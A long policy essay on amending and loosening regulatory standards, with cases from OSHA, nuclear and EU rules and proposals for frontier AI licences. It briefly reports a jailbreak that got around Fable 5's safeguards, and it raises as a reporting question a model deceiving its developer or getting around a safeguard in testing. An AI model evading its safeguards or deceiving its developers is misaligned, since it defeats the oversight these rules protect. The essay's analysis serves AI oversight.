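Employers can also fight a standard after it's finished. The quickest of the 58 OSHA standards updated exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, but a federal appeals court threw it out in 1992 because OSHA hadn't examined each chemical closely enough. OSHA then spent more than eight years on a standard to prevent injuries from repetitive work, and Congress cancelled it in 2001, a few months after OSHA issued it. Business groups had opposed both standards. But a labor federation had also challenged the chemical limits because it thought some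 were too weak, so the court's decision wasn't simply a win for employers.

Some of the delay comes from the law. In its first two years, OSHA could adopt existing industry standards without following its usual procedures. GAO found that the vast majority of the standards adopted this way had never been changed, even though the technology had changed. OSHA has no duty to review its standards regularly. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that their duty to review certain air pollution standards had helped them.

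Deadlines also seem to help. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 standards, and those took an average of 55 months, compared with about 100 for the other 49. Part of the gap may arise because Congress sets deadlines for easier or more urgent problems, and because it exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures. GAO also couldn't always find out why a standard had taken so long, as its representative admitted in EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. Outside experts thought past defeats in court had made OSHA too cautious, while OSHA officials said they expected lawsuits whatever they did.

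OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard when workers are in grave danger, but it found the legal test so hard to meet that it issued none between 1983 and GAO's report.

### Whether courts have paralysed rulemaking

Many American legal scholars think OSHA's experience is typical. They argue that since the mid-1970s judges, presidents and Congress have put so many demands on agencies that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that agencies can't produce the rules the public needs in a reasonable time. On this view, a regulated company doesn't need a formal veto, because a credible threat to sue will make the agency spend years preparing its defence or give up.

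*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this against every rule of this kind that the Department of the Interior, which manages public land and protects endangered species, among other things, proposed between 1950 and 1990. The department finished nearly 89% of them before 1975 and nearly 88% afterwards, though it should have abandoned more proposals in the later period if the thesis were right.

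The agency's rulemaking did slow down after 1976. Before then, the agency finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and about 90% within a year. Afterwards, it finished only 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took about two years to reach 90%. Yackee and Yackee thought that was still reasonable, partly because a leading supporter of the ossification thesis had described one to two years as normal in the 1960s and complained of rules that took five.

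*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), their earlier study, covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and reached a similar conclusion. It even found that procedural requirements might speed rules up at first, although this benefit could fade or reverse as a proposal got older. Law professor William Jordan examined 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies. He found that the agencies usually achieved their policy goals anyway, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal.

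Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Interior study contradicted the ossification thesis, and questioned the study's methods, its choice of department and the period it covered. His shorter commentary of the same title suggested judging delay by the views of people who know what each agency is supposed to achieve, and said that many of them think delay causes serious problems. Their views are useful evidence, but people who spend their careers wanting more rules from an agency may be inclined to call it slow.

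The two sides are partly measuring different things. Yackee and Yackee measured time from the department's published proposal, and they acknowledged that they couldn't count rules that officials never proposed for fear of a fight. The same method would have missed more than half of OSHA's 93 months. *Handmaidens of the Legislature* looks at the earlier stage and finds that agencies routinely take years, and sometimes decades, to respond after Congress tells them they may regulate.

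GAO found that OSHA took about 50% longer than the EPA to approve new rules and at least twice as long as the Department of Transportation (Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012)). All three face lawsuits from powerful industries, so judicial review alone doesn't explain why OSHA is slower. What OSHA must prove probably matters more.

So the claim that courts have paralysed rulemaking is too strong, but the delays may still be harmful for AI. Even at the Interior Department, about a third of proposals after 1975 each took more than a year to finish. An AI safety threshold may need review every few months, so a developer could gain a good deal from a process that most lawyers would consider normal.

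### How AI companies influence the rules

The best evidence about AI companies dates from when they had few binding AI rules to resist. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities and policy groups, mostly in the United States. It defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest because of industry influence. Influence alone doesn't count, since companies can also persuade officials to adopt good rules.

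Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had. The experts mainly feared weak rules, or none at all. The table shows in how many interviews each kind of influence came up as important.

| Kind of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by choosing which risks officials discuss | 15 |
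| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Use of social or technical prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Delaying or disrupting formal procedures | 1 |

The last row doesn't show that developers, unlike employers fighting OSHA, don't rely on delay, because a company can't delay the revision of a standard that doesn't exist yet. The one expert who mentioned delay was talking about standards bodies, which were already at work. As governments adopt binding rules, developers will have more procedures they could use to delay revisions, but we can't tell from the early 2024 count whether they will use them.

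The interviews are also limited because none of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, and because the counts reflect what the experts noticed rather than how well each method worked. Public records support some of what they said. In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120%, and industry had hired 85% of them. One expert described companies trying to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

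Control of information could matter most for revising a standard. Nine interviews mentioned it, with examples such as OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. One expert complained of companies "stonewalling or slow-walking" official questions. If only the developer knows that its latest model can defeat a test, it doesn't have to argue against a better one. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, so it depends on the companies for much of what it would need to know.

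Companies can also get a rule loosened. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 AI chips to approved customers in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a Commerce Department investigation of an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers got in touch. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer.

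Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models, but its experience suggests that informal influence, unlike a legal veto, can depend on whether politicians like a company's leader. After a scandal involving Huang in late 2026, members of both parties pushed for stricter export controls.

Election spending is harder to connect to any particular rule. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The spending may have changed some races, but it didn't keep AI off the agenda. The November elections produced a Congress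 that seems more willing to regulate, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

Birhane and colleagues also listed 27 ways companies and governments can weaken AI regulation, and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. The most common involved shaping public debate and avoiding or stretching existing laws. Companies and officials often defended such conduct by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. The list is a useful guide to what a regulator should look for. But journalists write more about scandals than about routine cooperation, and the researchers say their study doesn't measure how much capture takes place.

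Ball doubts that capture by AI companies is the main danger. He argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might try to influence an AI regulator to protect themselves from the technology. Wei and colleagues' interviews give him some support, since only three discussed companies using AI policy to gain an advantage over competitors. But the experts were much more afraid that companies would block a stricter standard, which is a separate danger.

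Several leaders of AI developers called for government oversight during the autumn of 2026, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) points out that it is still unclear how much regulation they would accept in practice. Developers have not yet faced an attempt to tighten a binding federal standard.

### Telling a sound objection from a self-interested one

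When a company objects to a standard, it is more useful to ask whether anyone can check the objection than to look at the company's tactics or motive. A company can hire lawyers, ask for more evidence and warn about costs whether the standard it is delaying is good or bad. It can also want to save money and still be right. British network companies, for example, always have money at stake when they appeal against a price control, and they sometimes win.

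Merck had a plausible explanation for the heart attacks in its 2000 trial of Vioxx. It suggested that naproxen, the comparison drug, protected the heart, which would make Vioxx look dangerous even if it was harmless. A placebo-controlled trial could test this, and one later found that Vioxx did raise the risk. In 2001, a regulator could reasonably have taken Merck's explanation seriously and still put a warning on the label while it waited for the answer. But Merck had a veto, so the warning depended on its agreement as well as on the evidence.

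An industry's predictions about a new standard can be wrong, as they were for vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic that can cause a rare liver cancer. In 1974 OSHA wanted to limit workers' exposure to 1 part per million. Manufacturers said they couldn't meet the limit, but the courts let it stand, and most of the industry complied within a few years at much less than the predicted cost. OSHA couldn't have been certain of this in advance, but it could have asked the manufacturers exactly which step was impossible and whether any plant had tried it.

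With benzene, another chemical that causes cancer, the industry's objection was partly right. OSHA cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 in 1978. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because OSHA hadn't shown that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. In 1987 OSHA did the missing analysis and set the limit at 1 part per million again. Workers had the weaker protection for the seven years in between. The gap in the evidence was a good reason to do the analysis, but it didn't show that the old limit was safe.

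An AI regulator could ask the same thing about an objection to a new test. Suppose a developer says that a test for biological weapons risk gives too many false alarms. Independent evaluators could run the test on 20 older models that experts agree are harmless. The developer has a strong case for changing the test if it flags 12 of them, but a weak case if it flags only one. Even 12 false alarms wouldn't show that the regulator should go back to an older test that every model passes.

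A developer's other behaviour can suggest whether its objection to a test is sincere. A sincere developer should be willing to propose another test that is at least as demanding, and to let outsiders see the results it relies on. It should have raised the problem during the consultation, and it shouldn't have praised the same test when its own model passed. The objection is also more credible if people who gain nothing from a weaker standard share it. These signs aren't conclusive, because a developer may have good reasons to keep some results secret, particularly if they would help someone build a weapon. The regulator may therefore need evaluators with security clearance to check them.

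Asking for more evidence is a particularly ambiguous objection. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries have used to put off regulation until long after it was needed. It also warns that AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers who would supply the evidence. But regulators sometimes do need more evidence, as OSHA found with benzene. One way to tell the difference is to ask the company what result would change its mind, who should do the study and how long it would take. If the company can't name any such result, a lack of evidence is probably not its real reason for objecting.

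Public comments give a rough idea of how often companies support their claims. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract each comment's sources and checking samples by hand. For comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

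This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical studies, at least in public comments. It also fits poorly with the companies' calls for evidence-based policy. But trade associations represent many of the same companies, which may leave some of the detailed work to them. Tran and colleagues counted sources and didn't judge whether the arguments were correct. A developer's most important evidence may also be an unpublished test result, which wouldn't appear as a citation.

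Businesses weren't clearly more likely than others to cite their own work. When they did, 64% of the citations were to papers that hadn't yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. New AI research often appears before peer review, so this isn't a sign of bad faith, but a regulator may be the first outsider to check the result. The regulator could also record what each company predicted about earlier standards, compare it with what happened, and listen more carefully to objections from developers whose past warnings proved accurate.

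## Whether the power to revise is itself abused

Taking the veto away from developers leaves more power with whoever revises the rules. An official could use that power to make sudden demands of a company the government dislikes, or to relax rules that an industry finds expensive. Critics have accused the US government of doing both since 2025.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work, while the public could use Fable 5. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers volunteer such models for government review before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement (Mondaq, 2026).

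Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, meaning a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describe what happened the next day:

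1. Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A source at the company said they mentioned a national security threat but no details.
2. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and its own staff.
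3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

The administration blamed Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, then an administration adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. An official told Axios that officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Officials also worried about who had access to Mythos. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic had extended access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 on a government-approved list, and officials suspected one of them of ties to China.

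Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government had overreacted. But the letter gave no specific reasons, so outsiders had little to compare with the company's account.

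Commerce relied on export law, which lets it privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has done this fairly regularly for chip exports to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

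The second power fit poorly because the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software generally wasn't one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

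No court decided the matter. Legion, a legal software company with engineers in Canada, sued on 23 June and said that losing Fable threatened its survival, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Legion then dropped its case, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

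By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to some future models, plus staff and computing for joint research. Some of this cooperation predated the order, so it's hard to tell how much of it Anthropic offered to get the controls lifted.

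### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government was licensing AI models without legal authority. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider release. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary review framework but didn't publish it. Officials were therefore deciding who could have a new model, and when, under criteria the public couldn't read. The think tank warned that a president could use this power to give his own party a model before an election, or to hold back a rival of a company he had invested in.

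The think tank accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objected to the lack of public rules. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, objected to the action itself. It pointed out that all software has flaws that need patching, and asked whether the government could now shut down an AI company's product whenever someone reported a flaw.

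The episode is good evidence that officials can use a vague power abruptly against one company. It is weaker evidence about how a regulator would behave under a proper licensing law, because Commerce was stretching a statute that Congress wrote for other purposes. A 90-minute deadline may be reasonable for stopping an attack in progress, but it is much too short for settling whether there is a serious danger.

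### Loosening the nuclear rules

Nuclear regulation has been moving in the other direction. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Proposals were due within 9 months and final rules within 18, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. Nuclear executives attended the signing, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. One of them, who heads the largest US plant operator, complained of having to answer "silly questions".

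The 18 months ended on 23 November 2026. In March, the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) counted 21 proposed rules that the NRC had published or would publish by July. The table shows how far some of the main changes had got by late November.

| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Simpler internal procedures | Final |
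| January 2026 | Conditional expiry dates for some regulations | Final, though the NRC withdrew part of it |
| March 2026 | New way to license advanced reactors, begun before the order | Final |
| July 2026 | End of the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable | Proposed; could take effect in early 2027 |
| October 2026 | Reactor developers can reuse data from government test projects | Final |
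| 3 November 2026 | Faster hearings when someone contests a licence | Final, for cases announced from 3 December |
| 17 November 2026 | Smaller role for the NRC's safety advisers | Due in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December |

Several of these changes mainly concern speed and paperwork, and some may do no harm. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that after objections to the October rule, the NRC added a passage confirming that safety standards would stay the same. The November change to the safety advisory committee's role could matter more for future revisions. The committee can currently recommend that the NRC start writing a rule, and the NRC must respond within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would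 lose this formal way to press for stricter rules.

The most disputed proposal would end the 50-year-old ALARA principle, which requires plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The legal limits would stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, but plants would no longer have a general duty to keep exposure as far below them as they reasonably could. The industry had long argued that ALARA was costly and uncertain, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026).

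The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a speed limit of 55 with an extra rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) also quotes a radiation health physicist who thought the principle was fair but had led companies to adopt ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, said that removing it would weaken companies' incentive to protect workers and the public. Nuclear companies did not need a veto to get the proposal to remove ALARA, whether it is a sensible correction or a favor to the industry.

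### Europe's delay for high-risk AI

The EU loosened its AI rules through ordinary legislation. Under the original AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to the National Law Review, the first group of duties now starts on 2 December 2027 and the second on 2 August 2028.

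More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Their argument was fair, because it is hard to follow standards that haven't been written. But companies' own experts help write the standards, so an industry can benefit when the committees are late. The delay wasn't a general retreat, since the same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material and didn't postpone the duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

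### Why removing the veto doesn't prevent loosening

A veto only matters when a firm dislikes a change. In the earlier licensing example, the rule's strictness is 3 and the firm's payoff is 4. If a new regulator wanted to lower the strictness to 1, the firm would agree because its payoff would rise to 6.

| Strictness the regulator wants | Result if the firm has a veto | Result if it has none |
|---|---|---|
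| 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The people who might be harmed don't have a vote in either case, but removing the firm's veto can help them later. If a third regulator wants to return to 3, a firm with a veto can refuse and keep the rule at 1 for as long as its licence lasts. Without the veto, a lax regulator's rule lasts only until a stricter regulator changes it, though a disaster could still happen before then.

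### Criteria, reasons and courts

A legislature can require the regulator to meet criteria set in law, publish its reasons and defend them in court. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, published a proposal of this kind after the June order. Under the proposal, the government would need an independently validated finding and a written decision before restricting a model, and the restriction would lapse if the government missed a deadline.

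The same requirements can also make it harder to loosen standards. Trump ordered the NRC to consider limits below which radiation would count as safe, but the NRC decided that the science didn't support them. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that keeping the old model of radiation risk makes the proposal easier to defend in court. So the need for evidence probably helped rule out these limits, though it didn't save ALARA.

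Publishing the reasons for a decision is most useful beforehand, while critics can still change it. Morgan Lewis (2025) noted that the NRC issued its first rule under Trump's order without asking for public comments. To change its safety advisers' role, the NRC used a fast procedure meant for rules that nobody is likely to oppose. An AI law could allow such shortcuts only for tightening standards in an emergency, and require a full consultation before loosening them.

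American courts make an agency justify repealing a rule much as they make it justify a new one. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court rejected that decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), partly because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The challengers included insurers, who pay claims from car crashes and could afford to sue.

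A regulator's decision to weaken an AI standard may be harder to challenge in court than a decision to tighten one. A federal court will hear a case only if the rule injures the person who brings it. A developer can easily show an injury when a standard costs it money, but a member of the public may struggle to show one when a weaker standard slightly raises everybody's risk. Congress can't fully solve this by letting anyone sue, because the requirement comes from the Constitution. Insurers might be able to sue, as might a company that has to defend its network against a more dangerous model.

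Court review can also be slow and uncertain, especially when the government cites national security. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A California judge ruled in August that this was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But in September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider.

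ARI would speed up review by making the government go to court. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a judge to extend it, and the judge would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Under this rule, the June order would have lapsed the following Monday afternoon unless Commerce was ready to defend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could have lasted the whole 18 days without a court examining the technical evidence. Anthropic's draft bill would favor developers more by making the government persuade a judge first.

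### Different majorities for tightening and loosening

A law could also make loosening require more votes than tightening. On a five-member commission, for example, tightening a standard could take three votes and loosening one could take four. An industry that won over three members could then prevent any tightening but couldn't get the existing standard repealed.

A standard that relies on a saturated test might become ineffective without being repealed. A four-vote rule guards against repeal but doesn't prevent neglect, so it would have to come with a duty to replace tests that no longer work.

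The extra vote also helps only if the members are independent. No more than three of the NRC's five commissioners can belong to one party, so with a full commission a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside the largest party. But President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025, and a president who can dismiss commissioners at will can probably get a fourth vote. The NRC must also now submit its rules to a White House office, which reviews the significant ones and takes 70 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

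### A rule against lowering protection

ARI proposes a no-lowering rule. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but it could never give the public "lower safety margins" than in the previous cycle.

American law already has a similar rule for household appliances. The Department of Energy can't reduce a minimum efficiency standard after setting it. In 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration raised the minimum for central air conditioners to 13 on the standard efficiency scale. The Bush administration tried to cut it to 12, but a federal appeals court blocked the change in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). The rule worked against a regulator that wanted to help much of the industry, and it was fairly easy to apply because both standards were numbers on the same scale.

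AI safety has no such scale, and ARI's blueprint doesn't define a safety margin. The dispute over ALARA shows how much the definition matters. If the margin is the legal limit, ending ALARA doesn't reduce it. But if the average dose for a plant's workers then rose from 0.2 to 0.4 rem a year, still far below the limit of 5, their added risk of cancer would double under the risk model the NRC still uses.

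An AI standard could have the opposite problem, where its wording gets weaker while the public stays just as safe. Suppose developers must block 99% of dangerous requests and people make 10,000 a year, so the model answers 100. If requests grow to 50,000, the same standard allows 500 answers. The regulator then relaxes the figure to 98%, but also requires monitoring that stops nine tenths of the answered requests before they do harm. The model now answers 1,000 of the 50,000 requests, and monitoring stops all but 100 of those.

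A court that looked only at the percentage would reject this change, even though it undoes the damage from the growth in requests. Expected harm is a better measure of the margin, but someone has to estimate how often people misuse the model and how much damage they do. A regulator that wanted to help the industry could choose convenient estimates. This would be harder if the regulator had to publish its method in advance and let an independent body calculate the estimates.

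The no-lowering rule causes more trouble when a standard turns out to be a mistake. If the danger never existed, the regulator can drop the standard, because that makes no one less safe. But some standards reduce a real risk only slightly while greatly hindering useful work. Anthropic's new filter, for example, blocks more harmless coding requests. If a regulator made such a filter compulsory, it might later find that the filter stopped few attacks and made it harder for many people to fix their software. Relaxing the requirement would let a few more attacks through, so ARI's rule would probably forbid the change, and only Congress could correct the mistake.

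A regulator that expects to be unable to drop a standard may not adopt it in the first place. Suppose a new standard has a 40% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 60% chance of being a mistake that does 8 units of harm a year. If the regulator can drop a mistaken standard after one year, the expected gain over five years is 20 − 4.8, or 15.2. If it can never drop the standard, the expected result is 20 − 24, a loss of 4. One solution is to make a new standard part of the protected minimum only after a trial period of about a year.

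### When the whole law expires

ARI's entire plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, the Government Accountability Office would review how well each part had worked. Expiry would let Congress correct mistakes that the no-lowering rule had locked in and would end a system that officials had abused. But it would also change the reversion point from the latest federal standards to no federal standards.

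To repeal a permanent law, opponents usually need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. When a law is about to expire, its supporters need all three to renew it, so opponents can end it with 41 senators.

The need for renewal gives the law's opponents a strong bargaining position. Suppose the regulator has raised the standard to strictness 7 by the ninth year. Supporters of the law would rather have 3 than nothing, so a determined minority can block renewal unless the standard drops to 3. The no-lowering rule wouldn't prevent this, because it binds the regulator and not Congress. A developer facing an expensive new standard in year eight would also have a good reason to stall.

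In July 2023 the US House voted 409 to 1 to extend the federal security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a full debate and vote, and the rules expired two days later. The chemical industry's main trade group had supported renewal. Expiry therefore helps whoever prefers no rule, and that may not be the regulated industry.

An administration that wants fewer rules can also use expiry dates deliberately. The NRC's January 2026 rule attached expiry dates to some of the agency's existing regulations, as JD Supra's *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* describes.

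ARI's plan would soften the effect of expiry somewhat, because the stricter state laws it leaves in place would survive if the federal law lapsed. Congress could also keep the nine-year review without the expiry date. The law could renew automatically, as the European Commission's power over its computing threshold does, so that opponents would have to win a vote to end it.

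## How a frontier AI licence could be amended without the holder's consent

A legislature could borrow most of an amendment procedure from other industries. It could take the power to change licences from American nuclear and broadcasting law, a system of notice and appeal from British energy law, and a procedure for emergencies from ARI's blueprint. The main change would be to make the process quicker, because AI standards go out of date much faster than the rules for power stations.

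### A power to amend in every licence

Each licence would say that the regulator can change any of its conditions. American nuclear licences have worked this way since 1954. The U.S. Code's *Modification of license* section makes the terms of every licence "subject to amendment, revision, or modification" when the law or the regulator's rules change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept this power in its new rules for advanced reactors (eCFR, *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*), even as it loosened other requirements.

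Broadcasters hold their licences on similar terms. The U.S. Code's *Modification by Commission of station licenses or construction permits; burden of proof* section lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) change a station's licence when it judges that this would serve the public interest. In *Peoples Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1953), a case about a national plan for television channels, the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could do this even though the station hadn't applied for a change.

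An AI licence needs wording as general as this, because a reopener clause that lists particular subjects won't cover a hazard nobody foresaw. A change should also apply to licences the regulator grants later. Britain's *Electricity Act 1989* requires this for standard conditions, so a newcomer can't start on older, easier terms.

### What only the legislature could change

The statute would fix the limits on the regulator's power, including developers' right of appeal, and leave other parts of the system to the regulator. Otherwise, the regulator could remove a developer's right of appeal just before a dispute.

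| Part of the system | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the licence, and the criteria every condition must meet | Legislature |
| Original areas of risk | Regulator to add, legislature to remove |
| Tests, pass marks and required safeguards | Regulator |
| Computing threshold and the rules for counting compute | Regulator, in either direction |
| Time limits, appeal rights and emergency powers | Legislature |

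The regulator has to be able to lower the computing threshold as well as raise it, which the FRONTIER Act wouldn't allow. ARI would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition of frontier models based on what they can do. The statute should also state its purpose broadly, to avoid a court defeat like the SEC's over shareholders' voting rights.

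### Who could propose a change

Anyone could propose an amendment to the regulator, as anyone can ask NERC for a new reliability standard. The regulator would have to reply within 30 days, with reasons, if the proposal came from a licence holder, the government's AI safety institute, or an outside researcher whose result a second team had reproduced. Requiring replication would filter out weak claims. Putting the duty to reply in the statute would stop the regulator from abolishing it, as the NRC plans to abolish its safety advisers' right to a reply within 90 days.

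The licence should require holders to report safeguards that don't work, because they will often be the first to find out and have little reason to tell anyone. Anthropic's June plan would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a model deceiving its developer would count only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke deception. If a company learned from such a test that its model could get around a safeguard, it might not have to report anything until the model did so outside testing. Anthropic's later draft bill would set a stricter duty for outside evaluators, who would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts.

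### Notice, evidence and reasons

The regulator would publish the draft condition, its reasons and the test results behind it, and allow 28 days for comments. It could show dangerous details only to reviewers with security clearance. It would then publish its decision and explain how it had dealt with the objections.

Britain's *Electricity Act 1989* also requires the regulator to explain any difference between the draft and final versions of a change. This is useful because a company that fails to stop a change may still persuade officials in private to weaken it.

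Private persuasion can work late in the process. In May 2026 President Trump invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch him sign an order on voluntary reviews of new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) reported that a few calls stopped the order just before the ceremony. He signed a version of it on 2 June. An AI law could require the regulator to publish a note of every contact about a draft, including calls from companies and ministers. Companies could still lobby, but critics could answer them before the decision.

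The regulator should also have to justify the change. The FCC bears the burden of proof when it holds a hearing on changing a licence. It would be reasonable to make an AI regulator show that the old condition has stopped working and that the new one would reduce the risk. It shouldn't have to show how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody has the data.

### When the change would take effect

The new condition would start on a fixed date, whether or not the developer had agreed to it or filed a revised safety framework. The regulator would have 14 days after the comment period ended to decide on a draft. If it missed that deadline, a draft that tightened a condition would take effect as published, unless the regulator withdrew it and gave reasons, while a draft that loosened one would lapse, so that a missed deadline couldn't weaken a standard.

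In Britain, a licence change takes effect 56 days after the decision, which is just long enough to settle any request to suspend it. The *Procedure for appeals under section 11C* allows 40 working days for such a request, including 20 for the company to apply. An AI law could halve each limit, so that a new condition could take effect after 28 days with any such request already settled.

The new condition would apply during the appeal. In 2023 the energy supplier Utilita challenged a new minimum capital requirement in the standard licence conditions. According to the CMA's *Financial resilience appeal 2023* (2023), Ofgem announced the requirement on 26 July, Utilita appealed on 23 August, and the CMA granted permission on 21 September and then had four months to rule. If appeals automatically suspended changes, one company could have kept the old condition for almost six months, from Ofgem's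 announcement to the CMA's deadline.

Developers would also need time to adjust. The new condition could apply to new releases after 28 days and to models already in use after 56 days. The regulator could allow longer if developers had to replace hardware, but the law should cap the extension, perhaps at six months. Without a cap, a company that had failed to block the condition could still delay it by arguing for more time.

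### Reviews and the end of the licence

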